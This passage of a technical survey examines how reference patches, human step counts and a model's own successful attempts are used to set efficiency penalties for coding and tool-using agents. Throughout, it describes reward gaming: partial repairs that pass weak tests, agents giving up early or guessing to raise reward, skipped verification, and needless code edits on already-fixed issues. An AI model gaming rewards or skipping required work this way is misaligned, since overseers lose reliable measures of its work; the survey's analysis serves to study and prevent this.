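A tangled reference makes the estimate too high, which is less dangerous than making it too low. Removing the extra lines by hand is difficult because people disagree about what belongs to a fix. Herbold and colleagues' labellers couldn't agree on about one production line in seven, far more than random slips would explain. Some extra changes are also justified. In Herzig and Zeller's example, a misleading method name caused a bug, so renaming the method should count as part of the fix.

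### Deleting pieces and rerunning the tests

A program can shrink a reference patch automatically. It removes a piece of the patch, reruns the tests, and restores the piece if any test fails. It repeats this until removing any single remaining piece would make a test fail. This adapts delta debugging, a technique that programmers originally used to find the smallest version of a program that still triggers a bug. The classic algorithm, ddmin, saves time by trying to remove large chunks before small ones.

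*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) explains that the technique assumes that if a set of pieces produces the result of interest, any larger set containing it will too. Patches often violate this assumption. Suppose a patch needlessly renames a function and updates the one line that calls it. Removing either edit alone breaks the program, but removing both is harmless. A search that tries removing one edit at a time will keep both, so the final patch can still contain unnecessary changes.

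Mathai and colleagues reduce this problem by using the history of the agent's work. Their method first tries to remove everything the agent changed between two test runs, then all changes to one file, and finally single edits. On Linux kernel bugs, the method removed 18% to 33% of the changed lines, depending on the agent. When they instead asked a model to minimize the patches, with the same tests available, it removed at most 13%. Many of its results were unusable because the bug came back or the patch grew.

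Deletion can't turn a long-winded solution into a short one. RECAP, for example, replaced four nearly identical "if" blocks with a single loop, which deletion alone could not have produced. A patch shrunk by deletion therefore gives an upper bound on the necessary footprint, but only if the tests cover everything the task requires.

If the tests are weak, the estimate left after deletion can be too small. Suppose a developer's patch for the invoicing program repaired both copies of the date routine in 40 lines and tidied other code in another 50. Deletion correctly removes the tidying. But if the tests exercise only one copy of the routine, it also removes the repair to the other and leaves 15 lines. A penalty based on that estimate would again favor the partial repair, so the original 90-line patch would have been a safer reference.

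Shrinking may have removed necessary code in real projects too. Herzig and Zeller cite an earlier study by Dallmeier, who reduced bug fixes from two open-source projects to the changes needed to pass the regression tests. On average, 50% of the changed statements remained. In Herbold and colleagues' data, people attributed about 70% of changed production lines to the fix, excluding documentation and whitespace. The projects and units differ, so the comparison only hints that passing the tests requires less of a patch than people attribute to the fix.

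SWE-bench's tests miss some differences in behaviour. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated new tests to find passing patches that behaved differently from the gold patch. On average, 82.7% of these patches had also passed all of the developers' tests. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, but a deletion that changes what the program does could easily pass the tests too.

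### What the 2026 audits imply

Two projects from 2026 try to repair or filter such tests. *SWE-ABS* strengthens a task's tests so that they accept the gold patch but reject an altered version of it. Strengthening the tests before shrinking a reference solution would protect more of the necessary code. But the new tests must check what the issue requires, and the instructions in *SWE-ABS* warn against tests that fit only the gold patch. For example, a test that requires the developer's exact helper function would make that function look necessary.

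*SWEPatchTest* (2026) started with 1,144 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model audited each task's issue, gold patch and test suite, and tasks were dropped if their tests were weak or tied to one implementation. Some other tasks were dropped because they were too easy, which left 619.

Weak tests accept incomplete patches, so the smallest passing patch may be smaller than the task requires. Tests tied to one implementation reject valid patches, possibly including the smallest, so the footprint estimate may be too high. A designer using a gold patch as a reference should therefore audit the tests first and shrink the patch only where they cover the whole request. Where they don't, the full gold patch is the safer estimate, even if it allows some waste.

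### Issues that are already fixed

Projects accumulate reports of bugs that someone has since fixed. The necessary code change for these issues is known to be zero, so an agent that receives one should leave the code alone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so, using 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the gold patch before giving the agent the original issue. Changes to tests, comments and documentation didn't count against the agent.

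The five models tested made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The instructions made a large difference to how often the models correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

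Under each of the last two instructions, Sonnet detected that the bug was already fixed in roughly 80% of runs. But it was much more likely to stop when the instruction presented stopping as an acceptable result. In a blog post on a related experiment, ETH SRI, the research group behind the study, blames training that rewards models for producing patches but not for concluding that none is needed.

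The same instruction, which permitted stopping, did harm when the earlier fix was wrong. In a second test, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the issue text, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of runs. Adding the instruction raised this to 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

Already-fixed issues could make good training tasks for a footprint penalty because the necessary change is known to be zero, so any code change is excess. The estimate has to be reset to zero, though, because the stored gold patch describes what the code needed before the fix, and using its size would allow that many needless lines. Training would also need issues with missing or faulty fixes, because an agent trained only on already-fixed issues could earn the full reward by never editing anything.

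## Human step sequences and reference tool calls

A patch shows an agent's final changes but not the steps it took to make them. Two agents can submit the same 40-line repair, one after 10 commands and the other after 200. The extra commands take time and money, and some may have effects outside the patch. To penalize them, a designer needs an estimate of how many steps the task required. For steps, the closest equivalent of a gold patch is a record of someone doing the task.

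### Human steps on desktop tasks

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, made such records for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and Thunderbird. Agents on OSWorld typically look at screenshots and act with the mouse and keyboard. Abhyankar and colleagues wanted to know why agents are so slow. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate takes a person under 30 seconds.

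Most OSWorld tasks come with a source, such as a forum answer that explains how to change a browser setting. Two computer science graduate students translated these sources into clicks and keystrokes. Where a task had no clear source, they worked out the steps themselves. They checked each other's sequences, then performed each one in OSWorld's virtual machine to confirm that it passed. They used keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, which they considered beyond a typical user. Each sequence is therefore the shortest the students could find, and an agent may find a shorter one.

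Each task has a single count, which includes every action, and a grouped count, which treats consecutive actions as one step if a person could perform them all correctly from the same screenshot. In an example from slides by Abhyankar and colleagues, the task is to print a report in black and white. The checkbox and the print button are both visible, so the two clicks form one step. Grouping reduces the average LibreOffice spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9, but the average Thunderbird task only from 9.6 to 8.8.

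Their Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) combines success with step counts. A completed task scores the human step count divided by the agent's, and a failed task scores zero. Then:

WES = average score × (1 − average steps on failed tasks / step limit)

Suppose an agent with a limit of 50 steps attempts four tasks that each take a person 6 steps. It completes two, in 8 and 12 steps, and fails the others after 20 and 40. The average score is (0.75 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.31. The failures used 30 steps on average, so the multiplier is 1 − 30/50, or 0.4, and the WES is 0.125.

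The best-scoring agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks but had a WES of 15.6% with single steps and 9.6% with grouped steps. Abhyankar and colleagues divide the success rate by these scores and conclude that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This overstates the excess, because WES also falls when an agent spends many steps on tasks it fails. In the four-task example, the same division gives 0.5 / 0.125 = 4, but the agent took only 1.3 and 2 times as many steps as the human on the two tasks it completed.

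An earlier version of the paper reported Agent S2's average score without the failure multiplier as 28.2% for single steps and 17.4% for grouped steps. Dividing the success rate by these scores gives 1.5 and 2.4, which are better estimates of the excess on completed tasks. The multiplier would also be a poor training reward, since an agent could raise its score by giving up early on hard tasks.

*UI-CUBE* (2025) compares agent and human step counts on a different benchmark. On simple tasks, people needed 5.6 steps and agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many. On complex tasks, people needed 41.4 steps and agents took 1.2 to 2.1 times as many.

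### Newer agents and the choice of unit

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. It counted both individual actions and batches, which are single requests that may contain several actions.

| Agent, at low reasoning effort | Score | Batches per task | Actions per task |
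|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 5.9 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.6% | 14.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 33.6% | 39.5 | 40.3 |

Aggarwal and colleagues didn't compare these counts with human ones. In OSWorld-Human, the human averages for the nine applications range from 3.2 to 8.8 grouped steps and from 4.6 to 13.6 single steps. Astra's batch count falls within the human range for grouped steps, but its action count is above the human single-step average for every application. The comparison is rough because the agents' counts include failed attempts and deliberate waits, and the 50 tasks may differ in length from the full set.

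Even so, it shows how much the unit matters. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra at its highest reasoning effort to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6% while the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Batching several actions into one response makes an agent faster, but it also lets the agent lower its batch count without doing any less to the computer. A penalty meant to limit what an agent does should therefore count actions rather than batches.

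### A call budget with slack

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, used the number of reference tool calls in a training reward. They built 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop, with 343 tools in total. A larger teacher model carried out requests on these services, and its successful tool calls became the references. They then trained a smaller model on the same requests with GRPO.

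Much of their reward comes from coverage, the share of the reference steps that the model reproduces in a workable order. Coverage alone encourages a model to make extra calls, since each one is another chance to match the reference. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for calls above a budget B:

B = n + ⌈n × β⌉

penalty = −α × max(0, calls − B) / B

Here n is the number of reference calls, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, β sets the slack and α sets the strength. Both α and β are 0.5, and the penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward.

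For a reference solution of 3 calls, the slack is 1.5, rounded up to 2, so the budget is 5. For a reference solution of 12 calls, the slack is 6 and the budget is 18. A model that exceeds each budget by three calls gets a penalty of −0.5 × 3/5 = −0.30 on the short task and −0.5 × 3/18 = −0.083 on the long one. After weighting, the penalties are −0.045 and −0.0125.

The formula counts each parallel call separately. Suppose a request needs the balances of three accounts, and the teacher's reference solution gets them with three parallel calls. If those calls counted as one step, the budget would be 2, and a model that made the same three calls would get a penalty of −0.25.

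There is no efficiency penalty for making too few calls, because coverage already falls when a reference call is missing. This gives some protection against the inaction trap, because a model can't gain by dropping a necessary call that the reference contains. Requests that need no tools are scored separately, with 1 for making no calls and 0 for making any.

However, extra calls can lower the reward even within the budget. The reward includes a bonus, with a weight of 0.2, for the share of the model's calls that use a tool found in the reference, and looking something up with any other tool lowers that share. The table applies the published weights to a reference of three independent calls, assuming that every call the model makes is valid and has correct arguments.

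| Calls made | Coverage | Tool names | Efficiency | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three reference calls | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.300 |
| The same three and two lookups with other tools | 0.500 | 0.120 | 0 | 1.220 |
| The same three and five lookups with other tools | 0.500 | 0.075 | −0.045 | 1.130 |
| Only two of the three reference calls | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.133 |

Every row's total includes 0.6 for validity and arguments. With five lookups, the complete attempt scores slightly below the incomplete one, and most of the loss comes from the tool-name bonus, which has no slack.

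### What the experiments show

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models with four to eight billion parameters and tested them on three benchmarks. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench simulates customer service conversations, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning. All four models improved on all three benchmarks, by 0.1 to 10.2 points. They then retrained the smallest model with parts of the reward removed.

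| Version of Qwen3-4B | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Efficiency penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On BFCL and τ²-bench, a penalty without slack did worse than no penalty. One would expect this if the reference counts are often slightly too low for the model being trained.

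The evidence is thin, though. Abdelaziz and colleagues give one score per version, and when they replaced the teacher with another model, the same Qwen model's BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6. That drop is about as large as the one from removing the slack, yet they treat the results with the two teachers as equal within noise. They don't report how many calls the trained models made on the benchmarks. The efficiency penalty shrank during training for three of the four models, so those three did learn to stay closer to their budgets on the training tasks.

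*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) uses a simpler penalty that applies from the first extra call. The reward is up to 0.375 for correct tool names, up to 0.5 for correct arguments and 0.125 for valid formatting. If the model makes more calls than expected, the name and argument rewards are multiplied by expected calls / actual calls. Three correct calls score 1.0, but adding two extra calls reduces the score to 0.875 × 3/5 + 0.125 = 0.65. Two correct calls out of three score about 0.71, so an incomplete answer again scores higher than a complete one with two extra calls.

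That matters less in their setting, where models answer a single request with a list of calls and the reward compares that list with the expected one, so an exploratory call has no use. With milder penalties, Paprunia and colleagues had seen models add redundant calls to hedge their answers. The accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.1% to 71.1% after training with the full reward, but they didn't test how much the scaling penalty contributed.

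### Steps that the reference leaves out

Agents that act in a real environment need exploratory steps, which reference sequences tend to omit. The students who made OSWorld-Human usually had the forum answer, so they knew which menu to open. An agent without that answer may have to open some wrong menus first. Abdelaziz and colleagues' references also leave out exploratory steps. Their system used search and list tools to find real accounts, devices and other records before writing a request that mentioned them. The reference doesn't include those searches, but an agent may need to do them when a real user asks about "my savings account".

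Agents also need to check the screen after they act. Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with a faster desktop connection that returned screenshots within milliseconds. Actions per task rose from 19.1 to 27.1, partly because screenshots arrived before the application had responded. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot that didn't show it and had to request another. The tasks and the model were the same, so a reference count that allows enough screenshots at one connection speed could be too low at another.

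The number of actions a task takes also depends on the interface. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) cites an earlier study in which blind and low-vision users performed 2.9 times as many actions as sighted users. An agent that used a screen reader performed 3.0 times as many as one that didn't. A count recorded from a sighted person using a mouse would be too low a budget for the agent with the screen reader.

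If the budget is too tight, checking is an obvious step for an agent to skip, because it often doesn't change the result. Agents already check too little on long tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists skipped verification among the known failures on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

Multiple valid routes are a smaller problem for a budget than for a gold patch, provided the reward uses only the number of steps. An agent that finds a calendar event by listing the day's events makes no more calls than one that searches by title. But Abdelaziz and colleagues' coverage term requires the agent to use the same tools and argument names as the reference. If the reference searches for the event and then moves it, an agent that lists events instead of searching loses at least half of its coverage reward.

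Human counts can still show which tasks are larger. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six people and several agent configurations do 84 tasks in keyboard-operated terminal programs. Tasks that took people more keystrokes also tended to take the agents more. This supports a budget that grows with the human count, even if that count is wrong for an agent.

### Counting changes separately from looking

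One way to avoid penalizing exploration is to count only the steps that change something. *OSReward* (2026) separates these steps from the rest when it grades successful desktop runs. Redundant scrolling and clicks on empty space lower a run's efficiency grade, while unneeded changes to the user's data lower a separate grade for keeping to the user's intent. Of 439 graded runs, 380 had no such changes or other actions outside the user's intent.

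A penalty on changes alone would let an agent open as many menus as it needed, but it would also let the agent scroll aimlessly for an hour or read a user's private messages without losing reward. It also requires a way to tell which steps change something. This is fairly easy for named tools, since checking a balance and transferring money are different calls, but harder on a desktop, where the same click can open a menu or delete a file.

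*AgentLens* (2026) includes exploration in its count of coding agents' steps, which it sorts into exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration. It then flags specific kinds of waste, such as blind retries and unnecessary exploration. This avoids treating useful exploration as waste, but deciding which exploration was unnecessary again requires an estimate of what the task needed.

Slack avoids the need to classify steps. However, Abdelaziz and colleagues base it on the number of reference calls, and the amount of looking an agent needs depends on how unfamiliar the environment is. A task with one reference call has a budget of two, even if the agent has to check four things first, and a task with 12 has six spare calls, even if there is nothing to find out. Spare calls can also do harm, because the budget counts an extra deletion the same as an extra search. Where tools are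 clearly labelled as reading or writing, a designer could allow slack only for read calls and limit write calls to the number in the reference solution.

All of these methods need a reference, and long tasks often lack one. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, has no known minimum step counts, so it divides each task's score by the number of steps taken and averages the results. A perfect run of 20 steps scores 0.05 and a perfect run of 100 steps scores 0.01, even if neither agent wasted a step.

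## The fewest tool calls among successful attempts

When a task has no reference solution, we can estimate its necessary footprint from the model's own successful attempts. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of tool calls a question needs as the fewest used in any successful attempt. Its method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), assumes that for every question and model there is a smallest number of calls that leads to a correct answer.

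The fewest tool calls among a model's own successful attempts can be a better estimate for that model than a reference solution from another source, since the calls a task needs depend partly on the model. The method also needs no annotators or teacher model, only a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

### The reward formula

OTC-PO multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor for tool use:

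reward = α × r_correct × r_tool

Here r_correct is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a scaling constant that Wang and colleagues set to 1. The factor r_tool compares m, the number of calls in the attempt, with n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question:

- if m = 0 and n = 0: r_tool = 1
- if m > 0 and n = 0: r_tool = cos(mπ / (2m + c))
- if n > 0: r_tool = sin(mπ / (m + n))

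The constant c controls how fast the reward falls. Wang and colleagues set it to the limit on calls per question, which was 4 for searches and 3 for code runs. With a limit of 4, correct attempts earn the following rewards.

| Calls made (m) | Minimum of 0 (n = 0) | Minimum of 2 (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Two cells are empty because a correct attempt with fewer than two calls would itself become the new minimum.

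Even one call above the minimum lowers the reward. When n is above zero, the reward depends only on the ratio of m to n, so an attempt with twice the minimum earns 0.87 whether that means two extra calls or ten. But every success in the table earns at least 0.5 and every failure earns 0, so an agent can't gain by giving up. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, and the model then raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

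The minimum can be taken over the successful attempts in the current group or over all successful attempts at the task so far, in which case it can only fall during training. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the lowest count so far because this made training more stable and gave better results.

### Results, and the source of the 68.3% reduction

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine, and Qwen2.5-Math models to solve mathematics problems by running code. They compared the results with those of Search-R1 and ToRL, two existing methods that use the same tools but reward only correct answers. The table shows OTC-GRPO, the version of their method that uses the minimum. Natural Questions and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and AIME is a US mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

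| Model and test | Accuracy, success reward only | Accuracy, OTC-GRPO | Calls, success reward only | Calls, OTC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 31.2% | 36.5% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 34.1% | 36.6% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Math 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Math 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
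| Math 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Math 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Tool calls fell in every row. Accuracy rose on the search tasks, and each drop on AIME equals one problem. The prompt may explain part of the reduction in searches, because Wang and colleagues also told the search models to call the tool only when they lacked knowledge. They didn't change the code prompt, and calls fell by half or more there too.

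The paper's best-known figure, a reduction of up to 68.3% in calls, comes from OTC-PPO, which doesn't use the minimum. This version is for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older training method that doesn't compare several attempts at the same question in one training step. Wang and colleagues therefore used the formula for n = 0 on every question, in effect estimating that no question needs any tool. On Natural Questions, OTC-PPO cut the 7B model's searches from 3.28 to 1.04, with accuracy almost unchanged at 44.6%. The PPO baseline was also unusually wasteful, making nearly twice as many searches as the GRPO baseline. With the minimum, the largest reduction in the table above is 66.7%, on AIME 2024. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge that played no part in training, the 7B model's searches fell by about 75%, from 1.70 to 0.43.

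OTC-PPO did worse with the smaller model, whose accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. An estimate of zero would probably do more harm to a model that remembers fewer facts, although OTC-PPO and OTC-GRPO also differ in training method. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, adds that accuracy stays comparable "especially for the larger models".

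The minimum-based version may sometimes have suppressed necessary searches too. 2Wiki, a test not used in training, often requires combining facts from several articles. On this test, the 7B model's searches fell from 2.5 to 0.9 and its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%. Its accuracy held or rose on four other tests outside the training data.

### A later comparison with a different call limit

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, argue that group minima are biased estimates that leave redundant calls in place. This can happen when every successful attempt makes four calls but two would have been enough. The minimum is then four, so none of the attempts loses any reward.

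The paper's own method penalizes every call in a correct attempt, without estimating how many calls the question needs. It applies this penalty only to questions that the model answers correctly in more than 20% of its attempts, or at least four of the 16 attempts per question. The method treats such questions as easy enough for the model to learn to solve with fewer calls.

Fang and Sun compared AdaTIR with OTC-GRPO on AIME, using ToRL as the baseline.

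| Method | Call limit | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Calls, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Calls, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | 3 | 23.3% | 2.2 | 23.3% | 2.3 |
| OTC-GRPO | 3 | 20.0% | 1.1 | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| ToRL | 1 | 26.7% | 0.9 | 26.7% | 1.0 |
| AdaTIR | 1 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 26.7% | 0.7 |

Fang and Sun write that all the methods ran with a limit of one call, but the OTC-GRPO figures are those Wang and colleagues published for a limit of three. Fang and Sun had no access to the OTC code. They also started from the instruction-tuned version of the model, while Wang and colleagues started from the base version.

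The limit strongly affects accuracy per call. Fang and Sun report that AdaTIR's accuracy per call on AIME 2024 was more than 3.6 times that of OTC-GRPO. But ToRL's was 2.8 times as high with a limit of one as with a limit of three, without any efficiency reward. Compared with its baseline at the same limit, OTC-GRPO cut calls more than AdaTIR did, but AdaTIR had the better change in accuracy. On AIME 2024, AdaTIR solved two more problems than its baseline, while OTC-GRPO solved one fewer. The comparison can't show whether the minimum is a poor estimate.

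### The same idea for reasoning length

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, apply the same idea to the length of a model's written reasoning, measured in tokens. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the shortest correct one sets the target:

reward = α × correct − β × |length − target|

The experiments used α = 1 and α = 2, with β fixed at 0.001, so the reward drops by one point for every 1,000 tokens away from the target. If no attempt is correct, the target is the average length of all eight attempts. Failed attempts then lose reward for being unusually short as well as unusually long, so the model isn't pushed towards shorter answers on problems it can't yet solve.

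Yi and colleagues ran one experiment without that fallback. Whenever all eight attempts failed, they used the shortest one as the target, and they left the rest of the reward unchanged. Training collapsed within 100 steps.

With the full reward and α = 2, a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning became 62% shorter, both on mathematics and on other subjects. Average accuracy rose by 7.1% on mathematics and fell by about half a percent on other subjects, though on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 68.3% to 63.1%. An AI judge found that checking and self-correction made up a much smaller share of the shortened reasoning, down by about 14 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. Some of the lost checking was surely redundant, but a minimum taken from correct answers can't show which checks would have caught an error on another problem.

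Adding the length penalty instead of multiplying by it also lets a correct answer score below a wrong one. Suppose the shortest correct attempt has 2,000 tokens and another correct attempt has 5,000. With α = 2, the longer one scores 2 − 3 = −1, while a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.

### Why the number of successes changes the estimate

The minimum of a sample depends on the size of the sample. With few successes, the model may not have found an efficient route yet, so the minimum is often too high. With many, one unusual attempt can set it. If a fraction p of successful attempts use a shortcut, the chance that at least one of k successes uses it is

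1 − (1 − p)^k

For a shortcut found in 5% of successful attempts, the chance is 5% with one success, but 56% with 16.

Suppose a question requires two searches to answer properly, and that among the model's correct attempts, 5% make one search and guess the rest, 20% make two, 45% make three and 30% make four. The table gives the chance of each estimate.

| Correct attempts | Estimate of 1 (too low) | Estimate of 2 (right) | Estimate of 3 or 4 (too high) |
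|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% | 32% |
| 8 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| 16 | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| 48 | 91% | 9% | 0% |

The estimate is most reliable at around seven successes, and further successes make it less reliable. The last row covers training that keeps the lowest count, as in OTC-GRPO, when the model succeeds at the question 16 times on each of three occasions. By then the estimate is almost certainly too low.

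Yi and colleagues' formal definition of the optimal length guards against this problem by excluding responses whose probability is below a threshold. The sampled version they use in training has no threshold, so a single lucky answer can set the target.

The estimate also falls as a model improves, even if the model still uses tools the same way. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training greatly increased the share of mathematics problems that a model solved in all 16 attempts. A question with four successes early in training might have 16 later on. In the example above, that increase alone raises the chance of an estimate that is too low from 19% to 56%.

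### When a shortcut passes the check

A rare shortcut does no harm if it is a better way to do the task. The minimum should fall when a model learns a fact that it used to look up. But the minimum can't distinguish an attempt that needed fewer tool calls from one that skipped required work.

Suppose an agent has to fix the two faulty copies of the date routine in the invoicing program. Reading and editing both files takes four calls, and fixing only the copy that the tests exercise takes two. If all eight attempts in a group make the full repair, the minimum is four and each attempt gets a reward of 1. If one of them makes the partial repair, the minimum falls to two and the full repairs get 0.87 each. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the partial repair has an advantage of +2.65 and each full repair has an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages the seven attempts that fixed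 both copies.

The partial repair then becomes more common, so later groups are more likely to contain one, which strengthens the effect. A minimum taken from the current group can recover when a group contains no partial repair, but one that training carries forward stays at two permanently. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that an estimate taken from the model's own attempts changes as the model changes, and they fix theirs before training. When they reran OTC-PO on a model with 27 billion parameters, the model's tool calls fell almost to zero.

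A shortcut that passes only some of the time is less dangerous. Suppose the question is which of two novels came out first. An agent that guesses without searching is right half the time, and one lucky guess sets the minimum to zero. A correct attempt with two searches then earns 0.71, while guessing earns 0.5 on average because wrong guesses earn nothing. A correct attempt with four searches also earns 0.5, so an agent that checks its sources carefully does no better than one that guesses.

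This may explain why the minimum worked well in *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), even though a lucky guess could easily pass its check. *ToolSciVer* trains models to judge whether the tables and charts in a paper support or refute a claim, using tools that zoom in on a figure or read out its values. Its reward uses the OTC formula with the minimum from the current group. With this factor, a four-billion-parameter model made 0.74 calls per claim instead of 1.05, and its accuracy rose by four to five points on two benchmarks.

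### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One proposal is to replace the minimum with a low percentile, so that a single odd attempt can't set the estimate. In the search example with 16 successes, the minimum is right 43% of the time, the second-lowest count 75% and the third-lowest 76%. This hasn't been tested with any of the methods above. It would also stop working once the shortcut became common. If 20% of successes used it, the third-lowest count would come from a shortcut 65% of the time.

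The OTC formula would also need to change, because it lowers the reward for attempts that make fewer calls than the estimate. With an estimate of two, a correct answer without any search would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer. The max(0, …) in the general excess formula avoids this.

Another proposal is to apply the penalty only after a minimum number of successes. Fang and Sun tested a threshold of four successes out of 16, but only in combination with a penalty on every call. Their seven-billion-parameter model cut its calls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the question, and reports 18% to 25% fewer calls than ordinary GRPO with better results.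 However, a threshold reduces only one of the two errors in an estimate based on the minimum. In the search example, requiring four successes instead of one makes the estimate much less likely to be too high, but more likely to be too low.

Fang and Sun also limit the damage from a wrong penalty. They compute separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, then cap the efficiency part to keep it smaller than the correctness part. A correct attempt in a group with some failures therefore keeps a positive advantage no matter how many calls it makes. Without the cap, training collapsed after about 1,100 steps, and the model solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025. The cap offers less protection when every attempt passes, as in the invoicing example, because the correctness part is then zero and only a small fixed allowance limits the efficiency part.

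Better checks address the cause, since an attempt that fails the check can't set the minimum. Zhou and colleagues tighten the check slightly by requiring a valid final answer as well as the right verdict, but they didn't measure the effect of that rule. For the question about the two novels, a stricter check could require both publication dates to appear in the search results. That would exclude lucky guesses, but it would also exclude attempts in which a model correctly remembered both dates, and the minimum would then overstate how many tool calls that model needs.

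## Comparing edit sizes among successful repairs

An average over all the successful attempts in a group looks like a safer estimate than the minimum, which one odd attempt can set. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues base a penalty for code edits on such an average. They first trained models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and rewarded them only for correctness. The models repaired more programs as training went on, but their edits also grew, until the changes amounted to more than 60% of the lines in the buggy program.

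Larger edits also gave the models more chances to introduce new faults. One test function should round to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The buggy version rounds halves the wrong way, and changing two lines fixes it. A model trained on correctness alone rewrote the function from scratch, and its version rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

### Edit cost and fix1@1

Ke and colleagues define the edit cost of a repair as the smallest number of line insertions, deletions and replacements that produce it, divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. Replacing 2 lines of a 40-line function has an edit cost of 0.05. They count lines because developers review changes line by line, whereas Zhu and colleagues count tokens. When Ke and colleagues recounted the Verilog results in tokens, the edit-aware reward still performed far better.

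The two main scores are pass@1 and fix1@1. The pass@1 score is the percentage of single attempts that pass all the tests. The fix1@1 score counts an attempt only if it passes and its edit is no larger than the gold repair's. If the gold repair changes two lines, a working repair that changes three counts towards pass@1 but not fix1@1.

### The reward, step by step

The model makes a group of attempts at each buggy program, eight in the experiments, and the tests mark each one as correct or incorrect. If the share of correct attempts is below a threshold, every correct attempt earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0, as in ordinary training. If the share reaches the threshold, the correct attempts lose some reward according to their size:

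z = (edit cost − mean edit cost of the correct attempts) / their standard deviation

penalty = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

reward = 1 − β × penalty

The second line maps z to a value between 0 and 1, so a repair of average size has a penalty of 0.5. Incorrect attempts still earn 0. The main Python results for the larger model use a threshold of 0.8 and a weight β of 0.05.

Suppose four repairs of a 40-line function all pass. They change 1, 2, 3 and 10 lines, so the average is 4.

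| Lines changed | Edit cost | z | Penalty | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
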